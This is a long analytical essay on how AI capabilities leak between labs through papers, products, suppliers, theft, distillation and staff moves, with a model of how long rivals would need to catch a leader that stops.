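In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue against the idea of a race with China. They call AI knowledge "leaky" and think that a leader that speeds up often speeds up its competitors too, because each advance soon spreads. How soon and how completely an advance spreads depends on the channel.

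### Papers and products

A good paper explains a method well enough for others to repeat it. Google published its transformer paper in June 2017, and a year later OpenAI released its first GPT model, which was built on that design. Labs have since disclosed less. OpenAI gave GPT-3's size and the sources of its training text in a 2020 paper, but in its 2023 report on GPT-4 it withheld the model's size, design, training data and compute, citing competition and safety.

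When a lab releases a model, it shows its rivals what is possible, even if it publishes no research. Arbel and Tokson's main example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Researchers had long speculated that models would do better if they computed for longer before answering. In September 2024, o1 showed that they do, although OpenAI said little about how it had built the model. Competitors could then put people and chips into an approach they knew would work, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later.

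The time that o1's demonstration saved rivals is harder to estimate. Google released its first reasoning model in December 2024, three months after o1 appeared, which is hardly enough time to build one from scratch. If Google was already working on one, o1 may have sped up its release only a little.

Rivals also get smaller clues from a product from the day it goes on sale, though not enough to learn how to train such a model. Anyone can see how long a model takes over a problem, which tools it uses, where it fails and what it costs to use. Claude Fable, for example, costs $50 per million output tokens (a token is a word or part of one), according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026). Unless Anthropic sells at a loss, competitors can treat that price as a ceiling on the model's running costs and a hint about its size.

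### Suppliers, leaks and theft

Labs buy from many of the same chipmakers and cloud companies, and they hire the same contractors to write training tasks and grade answers. A contractor with two such clients knows which skills each is paying to improve. Labs treat this as a risk. After Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a large data contractor, in June 2025, Google and OpenAI moved to end their work with Scale. Cloud suppliers learn less about methods, but they see how much compute a customer orders and when. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to use compute from SpaceX, which owns the maker of the competing Grok models. No one seems to have published a measurement of how much knowledge passes between labs in these ways.

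Theft could give a rival the most in the shortest time. Someone who stole a model's weights could run it the same day and have the leader's current capability without training a model. But the weights don't include the training data, the code or the experience needed to build the next model. Staff who change employers can supply some of that experience. Arbel and Tokson mention at least one known breach of a major AI company, in which intruders took proprietary data, and suspect that others went undetected.

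Arbel and Tokson also admit that some knowledge doesn't leak. A few companies and countries have led for decades in stealth aircraft and in extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest computer chips. Those leads depend on factories, capital and manufacturing skill that nobody can write down completely. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through papers, paid access to models and hiring. The difference is only partial, because building a frontier model also takes enormous capital and practice with large training runs.

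### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer learn from a stronger model without knowing how anyone built it. The weaker model, or student, has usually already learned from a large body of text. Its developer writes questions about the skill it wants to improve, collects the stronger model's answers and throws out those it can show to be wrong. It then adjusts the student's weights so that the remaining answers become more probable. If *x* is the question and the teacher's answer consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₙ, training reduces this quantity:

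loss = −[log p(*y*₁ | *x*) + log p(*y*₂ | *x*, *y*₁) + … + log p(*y*ₙ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ₋₁)]

Each p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the answer so far. Outsiders normally get only the teacher's text, but a lab that distils its own model can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to all the other possible tokens, which contain much more information.

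The most valuable text for training a student model is the teacher model's reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that comes before its answer. A student trained on traces, rather than only on final answers, can learn to break a problem into steps, check a result and start again.

Developers can also use the stronger model as a grader. The student model attempts a task, the stronger model scores the attempt, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the student learns from its own attempts, it can go beyond imitating the stronger model. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved from collecting reasoning traces to combining machine-written data, data cleaning and training on preferences.

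### What students pick up from their teachers

Early results were discouraging for imitators. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on varying amounts of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on benchmarks, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that resembled their training data. They had learned ChatGPT's confident style, which impressed the raters, but not its knowledge. Using a better base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

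In 2025, reasoning traces became an important way to train one model on another's output. DeepSeek's paper on R1 described training smaller models on about 800,000 samples prepared with R1. DeepSeek also trained one small model by reinforcement learning alone, to see whether it could reach the same level without a teacher. Less than two weeks later, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, tested how few examples were needed. They chose 1,000 difficult and varied questions, collected reasoning traces from a Google model and trained a student on them in 26 minutes, using 16 chips.

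Both teams started from versions of the same 32-billion-parameter model by Alibaba and tested the results on AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics competition:

| Additional training | Student's score | Teacher's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | No teacher |
| 1,000 traces from Google's model (s1) | 57% | 60% |
| Reinforcement learning alone (DeepSeek) | 47% | No teacher |
| About 800,000 samples from R1 (DeepSeek) | 73% | 80% |

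The teams measured their scores in slightly different ways, so small differences between the scores mean little. The s1 score also includes a technique that makes the student keep thinking when it is about to stop. Without that technique, the student scored 50%. Training on all 59,000 questions in the original pool, instead of the chosen thousand, raised that only to 53%.

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics. Alibaba's model must already have had most of the knowledge it needed, and it learned from the traces how to apply it. This fits the 2023 result, because in both studies the student's ability depended heavily on its base model, which took a great deal of compute to build. The experiments test mathematics, where answers are easy to check, so they don't show that distillation transfers a frontier model's broad knowledge or reliability equally well. A White House memo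 of April 2026 made a similarly limited claim, that distilled products could "appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks", as ASIS International reported.

None of the student models in the table surpassed its teacher. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that exceeding the current limits of machine intelligence may still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

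### The accusations of 2026

American companies spent much of 2026 accusing Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had generated another 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*.

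Its September report gave much larger numbers, which EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists. The periods differ, so the last column converts them to daily averages:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
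| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

OpenAI gave fewer figures to support its accusations. In its February memo, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs (Taipei Times, 2026). In July its president, Greg Brockman, called Moonshot's Kimi K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled it from OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. By 30 September OpenAI was accusing Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

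DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's February allegations when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. DeepSeek had addressed part of the matter in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025. It wrote that the web pages in its training data contained many answers by OpenAI's models, but that it had not added them on purpose. The presence of those answers would also explain why its V3 model sometimes calls itself ChatGPT, which Arbel and Tokson cite as a sign of distillation.

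The Chinese government has replied more forcefully. After Kimi K3 came out, the Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, from the Georgetown research centre CSET. In September the ministry called the American claims groundless and the technique neutral, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) in the state-run Global Times. Anthropic agrees that distillation is legitimate when labs use it on their own models. The two sides disagree about permission, but a rival that learns from the leader depends on the leader with or without permission.

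The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much a rival learned. Even the 150,000 that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February are 150 times the number of examples used for s1, but some of them may not have been collected for training. According to Exame, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, and that Alibaba used Claude for research on reinforcement learning and model design. Alibaba would then have been using Claude as a research assistant, which helps a follower in a different way from copying its answers.

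Timing also limits how much a rival can learn from a leader's model. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 only 37 days later, on 16 July. If the allegation is true, the data could have shaped only the final stages of Kimi K3's training, and the rest of the model's ability must have come from elsewhere. Those final stages can move quickly. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

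### Copying needs a leader

When copying is easy, followers can stay close behind, but only while someone else leads. In the extreme case, every other lab could be just three months behind the leader and still be unable to make progress without it.

The American government believes that the Chinese labs are close to this extreme. According to CyberScoop, a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA describes distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of the labs' development strategy. Anthropic makes a slightly weaker claim, that the labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Neither has published an estimate of how good the Chinese models would be without distillation. Both want restrictions on Chinese companies, and Anthropic has a commercial reason to argue that competitors caught up by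 copying it.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) comes closest to putting a number on the dependence. It suggests that the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it stopped both distillation and China's access to restricted American chips. Chinese open-weight models have recently been about four to seven months behind, so stopping both would add about five to 20 months. This is a policy paper's forecast, and it doesn't separate the effect of distillation from that of chips. Guyot's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* (2026) notes that distillation lowers some costs but doesn't remove the shortage of computing power, so a Chinese lab that fails to take the lead may lack chips rather than ideas.

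DeepSeek's R1 is the best evidence that followers can also make their own advances. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so DeepSeek couldn't train on them. In an experiment called R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained its own base model by reinforcement learning, with automatic checks of its answers and no worked examples from a teacher model. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 71%. The base model may have absorbed some of OpenAI's text from the web, and DeepSeek knew from o1 that reasoning models worked. But DeepSeek still had to find a training method that worked, and it published that method when OpenAI had not published its own.

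In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, however, Mahmood called R1 the product of the first highly publicised distillation attack, and pointed out that DeepSeek's own paper described using external data to improve it. R1 did receive examples that R1-Zero did not. But R1-Zero made its large gain before those examples were added, so they can't explain it.

Knowledge has also flowed towards the leaders. Meta reportedly set up teams of engineers to work out DeepSeek's techniques after R1 came out, while DeepSeek had based some of its distilled models on Meta's open Llama models. Arbel and Tokson argue that the American lead had rested largely on chips and capital, but that o1 revealed an advance in methods, where Chinese labs could innovate and not just follow. The lags since then only partly support this. DeepSeek was the first competitor to match o1-mini, but American companies were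 the first to match every later OpenAI record.

That last fact matters more for the withdrawal of a single company than the dispute about China does. The most likely replacements for OpenAI or Anthropic are each other and Google, and all three have at times led and at times followed. They surely learn from each other's papers, products and former staff, and any of them might be slower without the others. But their position does not depend on the kind of large-scale distillation that the Chinese labs are accused of.

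The Chinese labs would also have other models to learn from. EconoTimes reports that the American agencies listed Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok as targets. If OpenAI closed, a lab that had distilled GPT could switch to Claude, as quickly as MiniMax apparently switched between two versions of Claude. The lab would lose only what GPT did better. Their dependence would become a serious obstacle if all the companies they copy stopped at about the same time.

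If the leading developer closed, its rivals would still have its papers, the answers they had already collected from its models, and the knowledge that its methods worked. These would help them much less in matching models it had never released.

### Whether secrecy has lengthened the lag

If followers depend heavily on copying, they should fall further behind when leaders reveal less. OpenAI began hiding full reasoning traces with o1 in 2024, and Anthropic has since restricted how users can move reasoning from its strongest models to weaker ones, according to its support page. In an October 2026 update, Anthropic said early results showed that its safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99% and the number of reasoning tokens they extracted by a factor of 10 to 100.

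These figures measure how much data distillers can collect, not how good their models are. The remaining data could still be plenty. One per cent of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba is about 1.5 million, nearly twice the number of samples that DeepSeek used to train its smaller models. Exchanges without the full reasoning would be worth less, however. Uren (2026), a cybersecurity writer, had predicted in July that America would not beat the distillation ecosystem.

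The measured lags don't show a clear effect either. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models rose from three months to four, but that change is well within the uncertainty of such estimates. Hiding reasoning traces at American labs may also have mattered less after January 2025, when R1 gave everyone a strong reasoning model whose traces they could read. Chinese models trained after Anthropic's new safeguards took effect will provide a better test. If distillation is the core of their developers' strategy, and other American labs protect their models equally well, those models should arrive noticeably later.

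## How long rivals need to catch a leader that has stopped

A follower that relies on copying slows down once its leader stops, because less remains to copy. In the earlier example, lab A is six points ahead of lab B and reached B's current level three months ago, so its raw lead is three months. Each month, B gains half a point from its own research and a quarter of the gap from copying, which is enough to keep pace while A advances. If A stops, B gains about 1.8 points in the first month but only about 0.7 in the fifth. It therefore takes five and a half months to catch up, longer than A's raw lead of three months.

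Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, the source of this mechanism, calls this copying "diffusion". B can learn from A only what A knows and B does not. While B is far behind, it can copy the answers to many problems. Once B has almost caught up, few answers are left to copy, and it has to do nearly all the work itself.

### The formula

Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap, and δ the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month. The follower's speed is *a* + δ*G*. Once the leader stops, nothing reopens the gap, so it shrinks at that speed:

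d*G*/d*t* = −(*a* + δ*G*)

If the gap is *G*₀ when the leader stops, its size *t* months later is:

*G*(*t*) = (*G*₀ + *a*/δ) e^(−δ*t*) − *a*/δ

The follower catches up when this reaches zero, which happens when e^(δ*t*) equals 1 + δ*G*₀/*a*. The fraction δ*G*₀/*a*, which Gan calls *u*, compares what the follower gains from the leader at the moment of the halt with what it gains from its own research. The result is:

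catch-up time = ln(1 + *u*) / δ

If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, the leader's speed was also *a* + δ*G*₀, and the raw lead was *G*₀/(*a* + δ*G*₀). Dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves an expression in *u* alone:

catch-up time / raw lead = (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*) / *u*

The ratio is 1 for a follower that copies nothing, and it rises without limit as *u* grows. When *u* is small, the ratio is roughly 1 + *u*/2. In the example of A and B, *u* is 3 and the ratio is 1.85.

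### A close rival and a distant one

By Epoch's September 2026 scores, the average delay without OpenAI is about seven weeks. If a rival is that far behind and *u* is 0.25, meaning that a fifth of its progress comes from the leader, the ratio is 1.25 × 0.223 / 0.25, or 1.12. The rival then catches up in about eight weeks, of which its dependence on the leader accounts for less than one. The one-fifth figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured this fraction for any pair of labs.

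The length of the lead matters much more for a rival like this. If Anthropic was 4 to 5 months ahead in November 2026, as a shaky comparison of scores suggested, the same *u* gives a catch-up time of 4.5 to 5.5 months.

Gan's main case is a follower that is six months behind and depends heavily on the leader. With *u* at 3.9, diffusion supplies 80% of the follower's progress. The ratio of catch-up time to the initial gap is 4.9 × 1.589 / 3.9, or 2.0, so the follower needs 12 months to catch up after the leader stops.

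These results assume that copying tapers off smoothly, but whether it does depends on how the leader withdraws. If the leader closes its products on the day it stops and rivals have stored nothing useful, the follower has only its own research. It then needs 1 + *u* times the raw lead, which is just under nine weeks for the close rival and 29 months for the distant one. At the other extreme, if each of the leader's ideas reaches the follower after a fixed delay equal to the lead, the follower keeps its full speed until it has used the last idea, and catches up in exactly seven weeks or six months. The smooth version lies between these extremes. They are less than two weeks apart for the close rival, so the assumption hardly matters there, but almost two years apart for the distant one.

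### Slower progress after the rival draws level

The frontier stands still until the follower catches up, and then moves at the follower's own speed. Because the follower had kept pace with the leader, that speed is the leader's old speed divided by 1 + *u*. Progress that used to take a year therefore takes 1 + *u* years, or 15 months when *u* is 0.25. A level that the leader would have reached *t* months after stopping is delayed by the catch-up time plus *u* × *t* months.

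For the close rival, a capability level due a year after the halt arrives almost five months late. The standstill accounts for a little under two of those months and the slower pace for the other three. For any level due more than about seven months after the halt, the slower pace adds more delay than the standstill.

With constant research speeds the delay would grow for ever, but labs keep adding chips. With compute growing as in Gan's scenario, the research capacity of both leader and follower doubles every year. The follower then needs log₂(1 + *u*) years of growth to make up for the diffusion it has lost, on top of its original lag. By Gan's equations, the delay levels off at the sum of the two:

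| Level the leader would have reached | Delay with the close rival | Delay with the distant rival |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately after the halt | 8 weeks | 12 months |
| A year later, at constant research speeds | 5 months | 59 months |
| A year later, with research capacity doubling yearly | 4 months | 27 months |
| Many years later, with research capacity doubling yearly | 5½ months | 35 months |

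The last two figures for the distant rival use a *u* of 4.4, because the version with growing compute needs a slightly higher value to produce the same 12-month catch-up.

A rival can avoid the slower pace if the withdrawal speeds up its own research by the fraction *u*. The close rival would need a 25% speedup, which it might conceivably get by acquiring the leader's former staff and chips. The distant rival would have to do research at almost five times its previous speed.

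Gan also calculates what happens if the leader slows down without stopping. The follower never overtakes as long as the leader's speed is at least that of the follower's own research, which is 80% of the leader's old speed in the close case and 20% in the distant one. The lead still shrinks. If the leader drops to 90% of its old speed, the close rival's seven-week lag settles at half its former size, measured in weeks of progress at the old pace. If the leader stopped completely soon afterwards, the standstill would be shorter than if it had stopped at the original gap.

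### Where the one-year figure comes from

Gan took both the lead and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation published in August 2026. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. It says catching up would take longer than the current lead because Chinese developers distil American models and use algorithms that Americans discovered, but it does not calculate the one-year estimate from these reasons. The project said the proposals were the product of "the better part of a week" and hoped to have a better-tested version within months.

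Other sources support the estimate of the lead. In written testimony to a House committee on China, Chan put the best Chinese models "several months or more" behind, and the open-weight models in Epoch's September table trailed by four to seven months. The one-year figure is harder to check, because American development has never halted. Gan's paper on risk ceilings also uses that figure, as a limit on how long a regulator can delay development, but takes it from the same post.

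The 12 months are therefore an assumption of Gan's model, and the follower's dependence on the leader is the result. That result is very sensitive to the assumption. Holding the catch-up time at a year and varying the lead across the AI Futures Project's range gives these values, at constant research speeds:

| Raw lead | *u* | Share of progress from the leader | Time for a year's worth of progress after catching up |
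|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 15.8 | 94% | 17 years |
| 6 months | 3.9 | 80% | 5 years |
| 8 months | 1.4 | 58% | 2½ years |

Varying the catch-up time has a similar effect. With a six-month lead, a catch-up time of nine months gives a *u* of 1.4, and 15 months gives 8.3. Catch-up time rises only slowly with *u*, while the later slowdown is proportional to *u*, so a modest error in the estimated catch-up time produces a much larger error in the forecast slowdown. A forecaster who accepts "about a year" therefore learns little about how fast Chinese AI would develop in the years after an American halt.

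Figures on computing power give some reason to think that Gan's *u* is too high even for China. His calibrated follower does its own research at 13% of the leader's speed at the same capability and date. Under his rule that research speed grows with the square root of compute, the leader could match that with 1.7% of its research compute. But the AI Futures Project's *Why America wins*, which cites chip spending in 2025, credits OpenAI with 5% to 10% of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek with barely 1%. By the same rule, a lab with a tenth to a fifth of the leader's compute should manage 32% to 45% of its speed. Gan also reports what happens to a follower six months behind as its own research gets stronger:

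| Own research speed relative to the leader's | Share of progress from the leader | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 81% | 12.0 months |
| 27% | 61% | 9.1 months |
| 42% | 41% | 7.6 months |
| 71% | None | 6.0 months |

Based on compute alone, a Chinese lab would need about seven to nine months to catch up, not 12. It could need longer if its chips or methods were worse. The shares have probably changed since that post.

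In the same study, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in only 4.4 months, because it repeats the leader's last six months of work with more chips than the leader had at the time. Such a follower would already have been gaining on the leader before the halt, so this case is relevant to a rival that has just expanded its data centres.

### A company is not a country

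Gan's follower is a national AI programme that faces a single foreign leader. If Anthropic stopped, its closest rival would probably be OpenAI, which, unlike that follower, has often led. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, OpenAI's best score on Epoch's index rose by 11.7 points, or about 16 points a year, while the whole frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year. OpenAI held the lead for all but 23 days between those two releases, so it made most of the gain without a stronger model to copy.

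A lab that can do this has a low *u*. The evidence is not conclusive, since Anthropic may now be moving faster than OpenAI did then, and OpenAI surely learned from labs that were ahead in particular skills. But a *u* near 4 would mean that OpenAI could manage only a fifth of the leader's pace by itself, which is very hard to believe given its record. A value like 0.25 is a more reasonable guess.

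Several labs would also remain after one company withdrew, and they would go on learning from one another. In Gan's equation, diffusion ends when the follower catches up, because the only other programme is the one that stopped. Here, *u* should count only what the rival learned from the departing company and could not have learned elsewhere. Suppose a fifth of a rival's progress comes from other labs, and half of that fifth from the company that leaves. The rival's speed then falls by 10% rather than 20%, and a year's worth of progress takes a little over 13 months.

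The model assumes smooth diffusion, so it leaves out theft of the leader's weights, which could let a rival catch up at once. The AI Futures Project warns that American companies are far from able to protect themselves against a determined state. It suggests that slowing development while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the highest levels of capability. By Gan's calculation, defences against gradual copying also lengthen the catch-up. Halving the diffusion rate before the leader stops raises the catch-up time for a follower six months behind from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

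All of this rests on an illustrative working paper by one economist, Gan, who calls the diffusion share "model-implied rather than directly measured". He used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and says he checked the output. The catch-up formula is short enough to check by hand. The doubtful part is the assumption that copying is proportional to the gap, for which Gan gives a plausible reason but no data.

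### How one could measure the dependence

The release dates of past models aren't enough to determine *u*. The essay *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* distinguishes a backward-looking gap, the time since the leader had the follower's present capability, from a forward-looking one, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's present capability. In Gan's model, the two gaps are equal for any value of *u* as long as the leader and follower advance at the same speed. A rival that copies nothing and one that copies almost everything can both trail by three months for years, and their progress differs only when the gap changes or the leader stops.

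One could therefore compare each lab's monthly gain with its distance from the leader. If the model is right, the points lie on a line with slope δ and value *a* at zero gap. The scores are too imprecise for this when rivals are close. Seven weeks of progress is about two points on Epoch's index, less than the margin of error for a single leading model. The method also needs dates for unreleased models and must adjust for compute, because a lab with many chips tends to be both fast and near the front. Chinese labs are about eight points behind on one estimate, so their data are more likely to give a usable result.

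Changes of leadership provide another test. A lab that depends on its rivals should slow down after taking the lead and speed up again after losing it. With *u* at 0.25, its speed would change by a fifth or a quarter, which might be visible in the lab's own research logs even if it wasn't in public benchmarks.

The essay *America First* asks for a more direct figure, the proportion of each new non-American model that is "downstream of the public capabilities of US models". A lab could estimate the share due to distillation by training the same model twice, once with a stronger model's outputs and once without. The difference would not include what the lab had learned from papers, products and former employees. Researchers could measure catch-up time directly from records of a long halt by a leading lab, with dated internal scores for its rivals. OpenAI's two-week pause in 2026 was too short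 for that.

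## Where researchers go when a lab stalls, splits or closes

A rival that can no longer learn from the leader's models could still hire the people who built them. No frontier developer has closed, so there is no example of one's entire staff looking for work at once. The closest cases are labs that split, sold their teams or lost most of their founders.

### The split that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with a group of former colleagues in 2021. Several had worked on GPT-3, including Tom Brown, who was first author on its paper. They knew how to train a large language model, but they had to raise money, rent chips and write their own code. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, a little over two years after Amodei left OpenAI. Claude 3 Opus took first place on Epoch's index about a year later.

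After the departures, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and no competitor matched GPT-4 for almost a year. The split may still have slowed OpenAI down. GPT-3 came 15 months after GPT-2, but GPT-4 took another 34 months. That comparison is weak evidence, because GPT-4 needed a much larger training system and OpenAI spent about half a year testing the finished model. In the long run, the departures gave OpenAI a strong competitor and probably sped up frontier development.

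### OpenAI's staff in November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday, Microsoft had offered him a job, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him there. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days, so the employees did not need to leave.

Almost an entire lab can apparently agree to move over a weekend if one company offers everyone a place. Microsoft was an unusually good destination because it ran the data centres OpenAI used and held a licence to OpenAI's models, so the team could have kept working with much of what it had built. But signing a letter is much easier than changing jobs, and nobody knows how many employees would have gone to Microsoft. Many had a strong financial reason to want Altman back and the company intact, because they were about to sell shares at a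 price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

### Companies that hired whole teams

In 2024 and 2025, large technology companies hired the leaders and many of the researchers of several AI startups. They usually also paid to license the startups' technology, which compensated investors without a formal takeover.

| Startup and new employer | Date | Who moved | A later release in their area | Time between |
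|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection to Microsoft | March 2024 | Two founders and most of about 70 staff | MAI-1-preview, a language model | 17 months |
| Adept to Amazon | June 2024 | The chief executive and much of the team | Nova Act, which operates a web browser | 9 months |
| Character.AI to Google | August 2024 | Both founders and about 30 of 130 staff | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 months |
| Windsurf to Google | July 2025 | Two founders and about 40 staff | Antigravity, a programming tool | 4 months |

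These intervals are only a rough guide to how long people need to become productive. Google would have released a new Gemini model without hiring anyone from Character.AI, and the people it did hire may have been useful within weeks. The Windsurf team was quick partly because it built the same kind of tool as before, on a model Google was about to finish. Microsoft took longest, and its model ranked only 13th on a popular leaderboard, but until October 2025 its contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing human-level AI independently.

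The new employers in the table released something within four to 17 months, while Anthropic took more than two years to release its first product. The difference is plausible because the teams that joined large companies already had chips, data and software available.

A company that hires leading researchers may not keep them for long. Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, which brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer. He helped lead Gemini, then left for OpenAI less than two years after returning. In the same week, John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for Google DeepMind's protein model AlphaFold, left for Anthropic. Southern (2026) reported both departures in *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*.

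The startups kept their names, customers and code, but without the people who had left, neither kept trying to build frontier models. Character.AI stopped training its own large models, and Inflection turned to software for businesses.

### xAI and Thinking Machines

xAI lost its founders without selling itself to a competitor. Musk had started it in 2023 with eleven co-founders. Half of the founding team had left by 11 February 2026, as Nolan reported in *X-odus* (2026). By mid-March nine of the eleven had gone, along with about a dozen senior engineers, and the departures had stalled the company's biggest AI project, according to Fortune (2026). The last two left later that month, according to The Next Web (2026). Musk, whose space company SpaceX had by then taken over xAI, said that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it.

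Many of xAI's co-founders went on to start companies. Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss founded Epochal, which trains AI to predict events, and Igor Babuschkin helped start River AI, which works on personalised AI, according to RBC-Ukraine's *ИИ заглянет в прошлое интернета, чтобы предвидеть будущее*. Another co-founder, Kyle Kosic, had moved to OpenAI in 2024. Epochal launched in November 2026 with $100 million of Zhang's own money, and its first product lets AI agents browse the internet as it was on a chosen date (Faisal, 2026, *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million*). Epochal's work doesn't replace what its founders had done on xAI's general-purpose models.

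xAI kept its data centres and its owner's money, and it recovered fairly quickly. By 8 July, just over three months after the last co-founder left, it was preparing to release a model developed with Cursor, a maker of programming tools. The companies were aiming at Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today*. A target isn't a result, but the loss of every co-founder evidently had not ended xAI's work on large models.

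Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI chief technology officer Mira Murati founded in 2025, lost people to OpenAI, the company many of them had come from. Three members of its founding team returned there in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Another researcher, Devendra Chaplot, left for xAI in March (The Next Web, 2026), and Meta had already hired one of the co-founders. In July, Lilian Weng stepped down and rejoined OpenAI within days to work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI (Constantin, 2026). By then, only two of the six co-founders remained, and 13 of the 42 founding members had left (Huxiu, 2026).

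Weng is an example of how short the interruption can be. Huxiu notes that she knew OpenAI's research organisation from her earlier years there and was already interested in models that improve themselves. She wanted to give up the open-ended responsibilities of a co-founder but continue doing AI research.

### New labs and their limits

Senior researchers who leave large labs often found companies. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three well-known colleagues to start Discovery Loop, and that David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, had founded Ineffable Intelligence earlier that year. By December, Discovery Loop, which aims to speed up science with AI, had raised $1.2 billion and hired 43 people, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*.

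Researchers founded 29 new AI labs in two years and raised $23 billion in total, according to figures from The Economist that Singh (2026) cites in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*. That is a lot of money for new companies, but very little for a frontier developer. It is less than 5% of the $517 billion that, on one estimate, Anthropic committed to compute in eleven months. Fewer than 35% of the new labs had released a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever in June 2024, raised $8 billion and has chosen to develop only one product, a safe superintelligence.

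Anthropic grew from a small group into a leading lab, but it started when a frontier model cost far less to train. A group that left a lab in 2026 would find it much harder to catch up. Researchers who start new labs therefore mostly stop contributing to frontier AI for some years, unless their companies fail or they return to a large lab, as several people from Thinking Machines did.

### How many people change labs in ordinary years

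The venture firm SignalFire and the data company Zeki have both estimated how many people labs keep. SignalFire counted how many employees were still with a company two years after it hired them, as Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) explains. Zeki compared hires with departures among 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, using public information from August 2026. If people leave at a steady rate, SignalFire's figures imply the annual losses in this table:

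| Company | Still there after two years | Implied loss per year | Hires per departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% | About 2 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% | 20% | 3 |

DeepMind's hiring ratio is for the third quarter of 2026 and is down from about 12 in the spring of 2023. The others are for 2025. SignalFire's Meta figure seems to cover the whole company, not only its AI researchers. For comparison, about 9% of engineers at twelve large technology companies leave each year, according to SignalFire (2026).

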